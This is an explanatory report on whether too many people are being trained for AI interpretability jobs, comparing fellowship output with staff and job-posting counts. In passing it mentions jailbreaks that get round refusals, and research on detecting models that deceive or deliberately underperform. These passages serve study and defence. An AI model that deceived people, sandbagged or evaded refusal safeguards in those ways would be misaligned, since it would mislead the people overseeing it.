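# The Job Market for AI Safety Researchers Trained in Interpretability

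## Interpretability training, interpretability jobs and what oversupply would mean

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. One of its main branches is interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Since about 2022, charitable funders have paid for fellowships in which newcomers do research under a mentor for some weeks or months. Many of these newcomers have chosen interpretability for their main project. People disagree about whether there are enough interpretability jobs for them, and whether a surplus has left some without work, pushed others into different fields or lowered standards.

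A neural network turns an input into an output by doing simple arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called parameters. The intermediate results are called activations. Anyone who runs the network can read all of these numbers, but nobody knows in advance what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to identify the specific internal features and computations behind a network's behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compared the work to biology in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that training, like evolution, produces a complicated structure that nobody designed, and researchers must find out what its parts do.

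A newcomer's project might be to train a linear probe, a simple detector for one concept. Suppose the concept is harmfulness. The newcomer collects a few thousand requests, half of them harmful, feeds each one to a language model and records the activations at one layer, perhaps 4,000 numbers per request. A standard statistical procedure then finds a weight for each number, and a constant b, such that the score

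w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₀₀a₄₀₀₀ + b

is above zero for harmful requests and below zero for harmless ones. Geometrically, the weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a request lies along it. The serious test uses requests that played no part in the fitting, above all new kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals). Nanda and colleagues ran a study of this kind and found that jailbroken models often complied with a request even though their activations still marked it as harmful. Fellows have led well-known work in the same vein. Andy Arditi, one of Nanda's fellows, led the paper which found that a single direction governs whether a model refuses. Such projects need little computing power and give results quickly, so they suit a short programme.

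### From application to job search

MATS, a large AI safety fellowship founded in 2021, has the fullest alumni data and shows how the route works. By January 2026 it had supported over 500 people across all research areas, including interpretability. Applicants for the Winter 2027 cohort first submitted a general application with a short reasoning test. Those on the experimental track then took assessments of coding and of research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance. Mentors interviewed and ranked the remaining candidates, the candidates ranked the mentors' projects, and a matching process produced the offers.

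The programme lasts 12 weeks, full time, in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, housing, and at least an hour a week with the mentor. Fellows usually submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 or 12 months, which requires a strong project and the mentor's endorsement. Roughly 80% of recent applicants for the extension got one, and about three-quarters of all fellows continue into it. Fellows therefore often start looking for a job long after the fellowship begins. Someone who applied in September 2026 and takes a 12-month extension may not need a job until 2028.

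An interpretability position is a paid job that mainly involves interpretability research or the engineering for it. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, employ people in these jobs, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability teams. Other employers include nonprofits such as Transluce, startups such as Goodfire, government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and universities. A funded doctoral place is partly a job and partly further training, so anyone counting positions has to state whether they include such places. Some fellowship alumni do independent research without an employer, usually on a short grant. People whose main fellowship project was in interpretability are "interpretability-trained", whatever they did afterwards.

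### What counts as oversupply

Oversupply, or a labour surplus, exists when more qualified people seek interpretability jobs at prevailing pay than there are openings. In *Labour Market Imbalances*, a guide from Canada's Labour Market Information Council, Adkins-Hackett and Chatoor (2025) associate a surplus with high unemployment and few vacancies, and a shortage with the reverse. They also warn that neither unemployment nor vacancies ever fall to zero, because searching and hiring take time. Filling a job in Canada took 44 days on average in 2023. A few alumni between jobs are therefore not a sign of oversupply, which requires a lasting gap between the number of job seekers and the number of openings.

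The word "qualified" makes the definition hard to apply. Employers with many applicants tend to raise the hiring bar, the lowest level of skill and experience at which they will make an offer. If "qualified" meant "above today's bar", each rise in the bar would shrink the measured surplus even though the same people were still looking for work. A usable test keeps the standard fixed, for instance by comparing candidates with the people employers hired for the same job two years earlier.

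How the occupation is defined matters just as much. In *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?*, Xue and Larson (2015) compared the market for scientists and engineers to a city's taxi ranks, where passengers may queue for taxis at one rank while taxis queue for passengers at another, so a citywide total describes neither. They estimated that a typical American engineering professor produces 6.9 new PhDs over a career. If the number of professorships stayed constant, about one in seven new PhDs could expect to become professors, yet some private employers were short of engineers at the same time. The ratio can also vary widely within a discipline. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* puts it at 2.5 in architectural engineering and 17.3 in environmental engineering for 2006 to 2021. There could likewise be a surplus of interpretability researchers during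 a general shortage of AI safety staff.

Three other conditions produce similar complaints from job seekers.

An employer has a shortage of supervisors when it has money for junior staff but too few senior people to direct them. Employers described this problem to MATS in interviews in late 2025. The shortage can cause an oversupply of juniors, and a rejected junior can't feel the difference between the two. The difference matters to a funder, because extra money creates few junior posts until somebody can supervise the new hires.

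When skills or seniority are mismatched, there may be enough people for the jobs, but they lack the skills or experience required. Adkins-Hackett and Chatoor give the example of a construction firm that cannot find specialists in a region with no general shortage of construction workers. An interpretability team would have the same problem if it needed engineers for a huge shared codebase but heard mainly from people who had written short experimental scripts.

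Prestigious jobs can be highly competitive without a surplus of researchers. If 500 people apply to one famous lab for five posts, most of them may already have jobs or may soon find interpretability work elsewhere. Someone who applies to ten employers is also counted ten times. Lopsided hiring results also don't show that the rejected applicants were much weaker. The statistical model in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows that a high enough hiring threshold turns small average differences between groups into several-fold differences in how often their members get a post.

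| Condition | Who is still looking | What happens to openings | What would relieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversupply | Many people who meet a fixed standard, after trying every kind of employer | They are few and fill quickly | More posts, or fewer entrants |
| Supervisor shortage | Many juniors and hardly any seniors | Senior posts stay open; junior budgets go unspent | More supervisors |
| Mismatch | Many people who lack the same skill or experience | They stay open for months despite many applicants | Different training, or redesigned jobs |
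| Competition for prestige | Few people, since most find interpretability work elsewhere | Famous employers fill posts quickly and others slowly | Nothing; this is a normal market |

The length of time that posts stay open is a major help in telling these conditions apart. *What is a skill shortage?*, from Australia's National Centre for Vocational Education Research (NCVER), treats it as the most important sign of a skill shortage. The conditions can also occur together, and Adkins-Hackett and Chatoor concede that unemployment and vacancy rates alone cannot distinguish them.

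### Stock and flow

Whether people find work depends on flows, meaning how many people start looking in a year and how many posts are added or fall vacant. Dividing the number of people ever trained by the number of posts doesn't measure this, because both are stocks, or totals at one date. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also uses flows, and its *Occupational openings and separations* defines openings as new jobs plus the jobs of people who leave the occupation. A researcher who moves from a university to a frontier lab fills one interpretability post and vacates another, so the move adds no net opening, although it may well produce two advertisements.

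A hypothetical field has 100 interpretability posts, all filled, and 400 people who have ever trained for them. Each year 60 more people finish a fellowship, and 20 of them want an interpretability post. Another ten people arrive from doctoral programmes and software jobs. About 15% of post-holders leave interpretability each year.

| | Year 1: the field grows | Year 2: growth stops |
|---|---|---|
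| People ever trained, at the start | 400 | 460 |
| Posts at the start | 100 | 130 |
| New posts | 30 | 0 |
| Posts that people leave | 15 | 20 |
| **Openings** | **45** | **20** |
| Seekers left over from the year before | 15 | 0 |
| New seekers | 30 | 30 |
| **Seekers** | **45** | **30** |
| Seekers without a post at the end | 0 | 10 |

In the first year there are four trained people for every post, but everyone who wants a post gets one, because most of the 400 either already hold one or prefer other work. In the second year the ratio falls to about 3.5 to one, but ten people who want a post don't get one. If nothing changes, that group grows by ten every year. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives a more extreme example, in which 500 new PhDs a year all want professorships and only 100 positions open. After five years, as many as 2,000 people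 could be competing if nobody gave up.

In most occupations, departures create far more job openings than growth does, according to BLS. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering*, simulated American university faculties and found that later retirement reduced hiring by about 20%. Interpretability is young and has few people near retirement, so its openings probably depend more on growth, and a pause in hiring would hurt newcomers sooner.

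### Why grants and repeat fellowships can hide unemployment

According to BLS's *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start now. Anyone who did paid work during the survey week, even temporary or part-time work, counts as employed, and interviewers do not ask them about job hunting. An alumna who lives on a four-month research grant and applies for jobs every evening would therefore normally count as employed.

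A second fellowship makes a fellow's employment status even less clear. If the stipend counts as pay, the fellow is employed. If it does not, a fellow who is committed until April and applying for jobs that start in May is not available for work, and so is outside the labour force, like the student in one of BLS's examples. Attending a training course does not count as an active search either. Fellowships' alumni surveys use looser categories than BLS, but the same difficulty arises when they count grants and further fellowships as "working in AI safety".

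Academic science has a close parallel in the postdoc, a temporary research job after the PhD. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) describes postdocs both as training and as "holding positions" in which people wait for a permanent post. It compares American biomedical postdocs before and after Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Postdocs lasted longer after the increase, with no significant change in publications overall. US citizens stayed longer but published no more, while immigrants with permanent residence published more but did not stay significantly longer. An extra interpretability fellowship could likewise be either training or a place to wait for a permanent job. To find out which, a survey has to ask whether the fellow had applied for permanent interpretability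 positions and would have left for one.

### What would confirm or refute the alleged effects

**Unemployment.** This claim would gain support if many interpretability-trained people were without paid work and actively looking a year after their funding ended, and if their share were higher than among alumni trained in other areas. A second count should add those who live on grants or repeat fellowships while they seek a post. Low figures on both counts would refute the claim but not oversupply, since people who can program and run experiments can usually find some other job. Xue and Larson make this point about science graduates, whose low unemployment rate leaves out those who are underemployed or have changed field.

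A forced pivot is a move from interpretability to other work by someone who wanted to stay and could not. The best evidence of one would be a record showing that a researcher stated a preference for interpretability before starting the job search, applied to several kinds of interpretability employer, was rejected, and took a job elsewhere. Someone who turned down an interpretability offer, or never applied for an interpretability job, pivoted by choice. Explanations given afterwards are weaker evidence, whether people say the move was forced or chosen, because people often come to prefer the job they got. Forced pivots can also happen without oversupply. A lab that closes its interpretability team forces people out even if few others are looking for interpretability jobs.

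**Lower standards.** An oversupply of candidates would usually be expected to raise hiring standards. Adkins-Hackett and Chatoor list greater selectivity among employers' responses to a surplus, and relaxed requirements among their responses to a shortage. Confirming that hiring standards have fallen would require evidence that employers now give the same job to people with less skill or experience than before; steady or rising requirements would refute the claim. Lower standards are more plausible in training programmes and research. Fellowships that expand quickly might admit weaker applicants, and falling scores on an unchanged admissions test would support this. With many people competing for jobs, some might rush out poor papers to get noticed, and a growing share of papers that fail replication would support that. Stable results on either measure would count against the corresponding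 idea. Acceptance rates can't show whether programmes have lowered their standards, because they fall whenever applications grow faster than places, however strong the additional applicants are.

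## How many people the fellowships trained, from programme records

To estimate how many people the fellowships trained in interpretability, we need the number of participants in each fellowship and the share whose main project was in interpretability. Headcounts are fairly easy to find. MATS gave the share for each of two winter cohorts, but for nearly every other programme the share is an assumption.

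### Two measures of one MATS cohort

MATS's Winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 scholars, as the programme then called its fellows. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of the talks at the closing symposium featured interpretability research, and that interpretability took up all of the first day. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37% of talks. Ryan Kidd, who managed and edited the retrospective, wrote in a comment beneath it that 44% of the scholars worked on interpretability. Nanda, one of the mentors, repeated that figure in the same discussion.

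44% of 63 people is 27.7, or about 28 scholars. Using 52% would give 33, but that figure is a share of talks, and there may not be exactly one talk per scholar.

The talks and Kidd's list are categorised differently. Kidd grouped scholars by research agenda, with 18% in evaluations and demonstrations and 17% in oversight and control. A scholar who tested a model for dangerous behaviour and also looked at its activations might count under evaluations in Kidd's list but give a talk that featured interpretability. Joint talks could also raise interpretability's share of talks. If the 28 interpretability scholars gave one talk each, and the other 35 scholars gave only 26 because some presented together, interpretability would make up 28 of 54 talks, or 52%. The better number is 28, because "interpretability-trained" describes people by their main project.

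Ten of those 28 were probably Nanda's scholars. He chose them through a remote training phase of about a month, which began with live research sessions, lectures, paper discussions and pair programming and ended in a research sprint. He admitted 30 people to the training and took ten into the main programme. Another 14 audited it, knowing they could not join the main programme. So 34 people had several weeks of teaching in mechanistic interpretability without a full fellowship project, compared with the 28 who had one. The estimates below exclude these 34, although they can apply for the same jobs.

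### Later MATS cohorts

The interpretability share was much smaller a year later. In an account of how it chose mentors for Winter 2024-25, MATS put 18 of 77 scholars, or 23%, in its interpretability track. Like Kidd's 44%, this is a share of scholars, not talks, but it is a little cruder because MATS sorted scholars by their mentor's track and warned that the tracks might not represent every mentor's research perfectly. On these figures, the number of interpretability scholars fell from 28 to 18 while the cohort grew by 14.

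MATS made about 120 offers for Summer 2026, according to its analysis of fellow selection (MATS, 2026), but there is no comparable figure for the share in interpretability. Interpretability no longer had its own track, and applicants chose among Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory and Compute Infrastructure. The analysis still treats empirical interpretability as a distinct group of research streams, but we can't tell from the tracks how many fellows joined those streams.

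Nanda's MATS stream had about 50 alumni in December 2025, according to *Neel Nanda*, the MATS page that describes the stream to applicants. He has worked with about 60 scholars, according to the 2026 version of the page. These totals must refer mainly to people who reached the main programme, since he put 30 through training in one winter alone. Some recent members of the stream may not have done interpretability in the strict sense, because Nanda now also accepts projects that use simpler methods, such as reading and editing a model's written chain of thought, when those suit the problem better.

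MATS has trained about 720 people in total, if its first autumn cohort, in 2026, had about 100 fellows. Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is largely machine-written, gives 213 scholars over the first five programmes, up to May 2024. That is plausible, since the fifth programme, Winter 2023-24, had 63. MATS's own total had passed 500 by January 2026, and the 120 places offered for that summer bring it to about 620. The autumn cohort, which ran until 4 December, was part of a move to three fellowships a year (MATS, 2026).

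The middle estimate assumes that the first 213 scholars had the same research mix as Winter 2023-24 and that everyone since has had the mix of Winter 2024-25:

213 × 0.44 + 507 × 0.23 ≈ 210 people

The total would be 166 if 23% of all 720 did interpretability, and 317 if 44% did. As a rough check, Nanda's stream supplied ten of the 28 interpretability scholars in Winter 2023-24. If that proportion was typical, its 60 alumni imply a total of about 168. This makes the higher figure look doubtful, although one cohort is weak evidence for the ratio.

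### Programmes other than MATS

The Anthropic Fellows Program places people with Anthropic's researchers for four months. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and lists six research areas, including mechanistic interpretability. If the fellows were split evenly among these areas, about 34 would have worked in interpretability. There is no evidence that the split is even, so the estimate is also calculated with interpretability shares of 10% and 44%.

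SPAR accepted about 300 people in one batch, roughly three times as many as MATS, according to a comment in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. SPAR can take more people more easily because it is remote, pays no stipend and allows part-time work. Many of these participants presumably have a job or study for a degree at the same time.

Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship in London. Of nine mentor entries in its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, one (11%) is for mechanistic interpretability, and the others include cooperative AI, legal evaluations and biosecurity. Mentors take different numbers of fellows, so the share of fellows working on mechanistic interpretability could be well above or below 11%.

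*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes two more London programmes. In LASR Labs, small teams spend 13 weeks taking a project from first idea to publication. The programme focuses on concrete threats and loss of control, and interpretability is only one of the methods a project might use. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp for engineers who want to move into alignment work. Larkin calls it a way to gain the skills that research programmes require, so its graduates count as interpretability-trained here only if they go on to a research fellowship.

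The best evidence for the size of the mid-sized programmes is indirect. Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, analysed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that they were a third to a half of everyone who had taken part. The MATS figures support this, since Clay found profiles for 218 of the roughly 500 people in the programme's own count, or about 44%. ERA (84 profiles), Pivotal (67), Apart (52) and PIBBSS (31) do at least some technical research, and their 234 profiles would correspond to between 468 and 702 people. This estimate leaves out GovAI, Talos, IAPS and the journalism fellowship Tarbell, which supplied the remaining profiles, on the assumption that they trained nobody in interpretability.

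### People who appear twice, and people who never appear

Adding up programme totals counts people more than once if they did more than one fellowship. Of the 647 people in Clay's data, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, with a few in both groups.

The right correction is to subtract the 12.4% of places whose holders had already done a fellowship. Everyone has exactly one first fellowship, so the number of places left equals the number of people, or about 88 people for every hundred places. Subtracting the 21.5% would remove too many, because it would exclude both of a person's fellowships instead of one.

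The rate differs a good deal between programmes. At MATS, 15.1% had done an earlier fellowship and 6.9% did a later one, while at ERA the figures were 9.5% and 20.2%. People seem to use some programmes as steps towards others. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by how ready an applicant should be, and places MATS, Anthropic Fellows and Astra (a five-month programme in Berkeley) at the most advanced stage. It describes the placement of individual programmes as partly a matter of impression. Clay's links still fit the general pattern, and show that 13 people had moved between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS.

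The true rate of repetition is probably higher than 12.4%. Clay notes that people are much less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn, and recent fellows have not yet had time to do another fellowship. But some of the earlier fellowships in Clay's data were at programmes that the estimates below leave out, so they cause no double counting in those estimates. These two errors at least partly offset each other, so the estimates use 12% throughout.

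Programme records also count fellows who were already in the job market or were years away from entering it. In Winter 2023-24, 48% of MATS scholars were studying for a degree. About 28% held a PhD or were working towards one, and 10% already held one, so roughly 18%, or 11 people, were doctoral students. Some would go straight back to their universities, and someone who returned to a PhD in 2024 may not start applying for jobs until 2027 or 2028. When asked what they would have done without MATS, 21% of scholars named a job at a technology company outside alignment, and some alumni told MATS that they had jobs to return to. Fellows who go back to an employer may never apply for a new job.

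Programme records also miss doctoral students in interpretability who never attend a fellowship like MATS. For example, the UVA School of Data Science announced in *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) that the company Mace AI would fund a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability, explainability and safety. A count of short training programmes would not include this position, even though it is called a fellowship. Adding all interpretability PhD students to all fellows would overcount, because people like the 11 doctoral students at MATS would be counted twice.

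Self-taught researchers are even harder to count. ARENA publishes its full curriculum, and Larkin recommends it to people who don't get a place. Of the Winter 2023-24 MATS scholars, 24% said that without the programme they would probably have done independent alignment research with no mentor. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places in Summer 2026, and some of those who missed out will have carried on alone. It is unknown how many of them chose interpretability.

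### The stock at the end of 2026

The table combines these figures. The assumed shares are 10%, 17% and 44% for Anthropic, and 10%, 15% and 23% for ERA, Pivotal, Apart and PIBBSS, whose work is more mixed. The shares for those four programmes are applied to 468, 585 and 702 people. The last adjustment is a guess and adds 10%, 25% or 50% for LASR Labs, Astra, other full-time programmes and any cohorts that came after Clay's count.

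| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (about 720 people) | 166 | 210 | 317 |
| Anthropic Fellows (about 200) | 20 | 34 | 88 |
| ERA, Pivotal, Apart and PIBBSS (468 to 702) | 47 | 88 | 161 |
| Repeat fellowships | −28 | −40 | −68 |
| Other programmes and later cohorts | +21 | +73 | +249 |
| **Interpretability-trained people** | **226** | **365** | **747** |

The fellowships therefore trained between about 225 and 750 people in interpretability, and 365 is a reasonable central estimate. More than half of that estimate comes from MATS, where some evidence supports the share of fellows counted as interpretability researchers. The high figure assumes that every MATS cohort had the same research mix as in 2023-24 and that the programmes with no interpretability count had many fellows, so the true number is more likely to be below 500 than above it.

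The table excludes SPAR and AI Safety Camp. If SPAR alone put 23% of a 300-person batch on interpretability projects, each batch would add 69 people with some experience of the field, and a few years of this could double the stock of trained people. They should be counted only if part-time, unpaid research makes somebody a serious candidate for an interpretability position. For most participants it probably doesn't, and those who do become serious candidates often take a full-time fellowship next, which adds them to the table.

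### The yearly flow

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. In late April 2026, its author gathered every post and document they could find from about the past three years on hiring needs and training routes in AI safety, but the post gives no calculation or source for the forecast. The forecast may come from the author's own unpublished research, as the acceptance rates just before it do. The author, who had been around AI safety for four months, also warns that the post may contain inaccuracies.

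The programmes whose size is known would supply about 1,040 places a year, roughly half the lower end of the forecast. MATS has about 320 places in 2026, across three cohorts of 100 to 120 people. SPAR would add 600 if it runs two batches a year, and Anthropic's 200 fellows since early 2025 work out at about 120 a year. Reaching the lower end of the forecast would take about another 20 programmes with 50 fellows each. This is possible, given how many small fellowships exist, but it isn't obvious that there are that many.

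It is also unclear whether the forecast covers only technical fellows. It appears in a passage on technical positions, but the author cautions that "research" in the hiring literature sometimes includes legal and policy work, and guesses that the number of fellows graduating from governance programmes each year is "in the mid-hundreds". If a total of 2,250 included 500 governance fellows, only 1,750 would be technical, and an interpretability share of 23% among those would be 18% of the total.

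For this reason, the low case below assumes a share of 15%. The middle case uses the 23% from Winter 2024-25 and the high case uses the 44% from Winter 2023-24, though these figures may not hold outside MATS. The next step removes part-time fellows from the count. SPAR alone could account for more than a quarter of all places, and the table assumes that full-time programmes provide 40%, 50% or 67% of the total.

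| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows graduating in 2026 | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| Interpretability share (assumed) | 15% | 23% | 44% |
| Interpretability fellows | 300 | 518 | 1,100 |
| Full-time share (assumed) | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| Full-time interpretability fellows | 120 | 259 | 737 |
| **After removing 12% for repeat fellowships** | **106** | **228** | **649** |

Before corrections, an estimated 300 to 1,100 people a year do an interpretability project in a fellowship. The corrections reduce this to about 105 to 650.

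The top of that range is not credible. It would mean that one year produced nearly as many interpretability-trained people as the highest estimate of how many there are in total. At a 23% share, MATS's 320 places yield 74 interpretability fellows a year, and a sixth of Anthropic's 120 yields 20, for a total of about 94. To reach the high figure, all the other full-time fellowships combined would have to train more than 500, although they are smaller and several of them spread their places over many subjects. To reach the middle figure of 228, they would have to train somewhat more than MATS and Anthropic do together. At the low figure, they would train almost no one.

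This evidence best fits an estimate that the fellowships train 100 to 250 new people in interpretability a year. If about half are still students, as in Winter 2023-24, only 50 to 125 could start a full-time job immediately. If there were also one new PhD graduate or self-taught researcher for every two fellows, 100 to 250 newcomers would be available for work, not counting students from earlier cohorts who finish their degrees that year.

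## How many interpretability positions exist, from staff counts and job advertisements

Nobody keeps an official register of interpretability positions, so an estimate has to start from counts of staff at AI safety organisations. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and gave each a founding year, one main topic and a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two half-time staff count as one FTE.

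McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then judged their size from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He called each final figure an intuitive guess. He estimated that the 68 organisations still active in 2025 had 620 FTEs, about twice his 2022 estimate of 300 for the field. Another version of his list gives 604.

He also fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 21% a year. The early totals are too high, because he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 headcount from the year of its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety staff in 2010 on this method. Inflated early figures flatten the curve, so real growth was probably faster. His own estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply

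(620 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 27% a year,

although part of that rise comes from organisations he had missed the first time. An annual survey of the field, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, puts growth at around 20%. That makes 21% a fair starting point for AI safety as a whole, but interpretability may have grown faster or slower.

### From 620 safety staff to 122 in interpretability

McAleese filed ten of the active organisations under interpretability.

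| Organisation | FTEs in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| **Total** | **122** |

These 122 FTEs are about a fifth of the 620. The total contains large overcounts and undercounts, mostly because each organisation is assigned only one topic.

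All 40 people counted at Anthropic were classed as interpretability staff, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability as only one of the company's 13 safety teams. Goodfire's 29 may also be an overcount, since it could include people in sales or administration.

However, the 122 excludes the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because McAleese filed Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs under miscellaneous safety research and OpenAI's 15 under language model safety. McAleese filed the UK AI Security Institute's 50 under evaluations, although some of its researchers examine models' activations for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and put Cadenza Labs, which works on lie detectors for language models, under language model safety.

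The largest gap in the count is probably university research. An academic who read it objected that many people do safety research full time at institutions that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and suggested looking at Chinese institutes in particular. McAleese agreed that he had used the staff of safety organisations as a stand-in for the field. Another reader noticed that his figures for past years had all risen between the 2022 and 2025 versions, and inferred that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the latest count, which would turn 122 into 183 to 244. This inference is shaky because McAleese had also changed how he calculated past years, but an undercount is plausible.

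Arb Research estimated FTEs by research topic instead of by employer, which avoids giving each organisation a single label. Six of its topics count as interpretability in the field's usage. The estimate for pragmatic interpretability comes from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a separate entry on the survey's website.

| Topic | What the researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
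|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithm inside a model | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split activations into separate, readable features | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools such as probes to safety problems | 30–60 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Read out what a model knows but doesn't state | 20–40 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model asserts what it believes to be false | 10–50 |
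| Model diffing | Find what changed inside a model after further training | 10–30 |

The six ranges add up to between 220 and 480, but some people appear under several topics. Leo Gao of OpenAI is listed under both reverse engineering and sparse coding, and Neel Nanda is listed under three other topics. The total could be as low as 100 if everyone in the smaller topics also did reverse engineering, or as high as 480 if nobody worked on more than one topic. This range is approximate because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. The FTE totals also include people who don't hold interpretability positions, such as fellows on stipends and researchers on four-month grants.

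### Team sizes in late 2026

Google DeepMind gives the best clues among the frontier labs. In August 2024 its staff estimated that the alignment and frontier safety teams had 30 to 50 people combined, depending on who counts as a member. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes seven research areas, including language model interpretability, but gives no headcounts. An even split of 50 people would put about seven in each area, which is close to the eight people who wrote the interpretability team's statement of its new strategy in late 2025. The team has probably grown since then, and a dozen people is a reasonable guess.

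Anthropic's team is almost certainly larger. In January 2026 the company posted Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* for people who might want to manage part of the team later. Anthropic had no manager openings at the time but was hiring research engineers and research scientists. McAleese's figure of 40 was probably too high for interpretability alone in 2025, but it may be about right after a year of hiring. OpenAI has an interpretability team within its Safety Systems group, but the figure of ten people for that team is little more than a guess.

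Among the startups, Goodfire has grown most visibly. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies, listed 40 employees there in June 2026, up from the 29 McAleese had counted nine months earlier. In October or later, Simplify, a job site, listed Goodfire as having 51 to 200 employees. The two sites may count differently, and not all of these employees do research.

Few recent figures exist for the other employers, so the estimates below start from McAleese's numbers and allow for some growth. The university estimates include funded doctoral places, as his group totals appear to do, and allow for research groups he left out.

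| Employer | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 40 | 70 |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Goodfire, technical staff only | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Transluce, Timaeus, Tilde, Guide Labs, Simplex and Decode | 36 | 44 | 55 |
| UK AI Security Institute and other government bodies | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Universities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| Organisations with another main topic, such as Cadenza Labs | 0 | 6 | 15 |
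| **Interpretability positions** | **121** | **200** | **340** |

The low total almost equals McAleese's 122, but only because the errors in his count happen to cancel out. The middle figure of 200 is well within Arb Research's range and is consistent with a remark in 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview with Nanda that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Universities account for the largest part of the gap between the middle and high totals. If doctoral places don't count as jobs, an estimate near the low end is more appropriate.

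### Possible new demand from investors and labs

The interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million within a year of its founding, with Anthropic among the investors, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). If one researcher costs $1 million a year in pay, computing and overheads, $150 million would support 50 researchers for three years.

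Goodfire's vacancies suggest that research will get only part of this money. In June 2026 it had 17 openings, including four in software engineering, two in AI and two in research. A month later it had 25, of which TrueUp classed 16 as marketing, sales, business operations or human resources, so at most nine were technical. This is normal for a company that has started to sell a product, but it means that growth in its total headcount overstates growth in interpretability positions. Goodfire has also started a fellowship for interpretability research, which adds to the supply of trained people.

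More companies could follow. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Ryan Kidd of MATS says there is plenty of funding for interpretability businesses but too few founders. A fellow who starts a company stops competing for existing jobs and may later hire other applicants.

OpenAI may become a second source of demand. In November 2026 it announced agreements for four outside organisations, including Goodfire and Transluce, to assess its models and safety work from within the company. Assessors with access to a frontier model may need more people who can study its internals. The agreements set the scope of each assessment but don't commit anyone to new hiring. If Goodfire and Transluce each added five interpretability staff for this work, the ten new posts would increase the middle estimate by 5%, but both could assign existing employees instead.

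### What the 80,000 Hours job board can show

Job advertisements measure demand more directly than staff counts, because they show where employers are trying to hire. The largest analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it requires. A fellow on the Astra programme obtained this data from 80,000 Hours and counted the tags for each type of employer. A posting can have several tags, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

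| Skill tag | All 3,654 postings | AI labs (645) | UK AI Security Institute (215) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 37.1% | 54.4% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | not reported |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% | 39.1% |

The AI labs in this analysis are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Almost half of their 645 postings had the information security tag, for work such as protecting a model from theft, and fewer had the research tag. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645, but its mix of skills was close to the group's. About 17% of the labs' postings had tags for both research and software engineering, the combination that best fits most interpretability work.

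These tags don't show how many jobs are in interpretability. The "research" tag covers interpretability, but also tests of dangerous capabilities, forecasting and some legal and policy work. Interpretability jobs may also have other tags. Anthropic has advertised for an interpretability scientist, an engineer to build research tools and an engineer to set up secure access to its models, which 80,000 Hours could reasonably have tagged as research, software engineering and information security respectively. A low share of research tags therefore doesn't mean that the labs want few interpretability staff.

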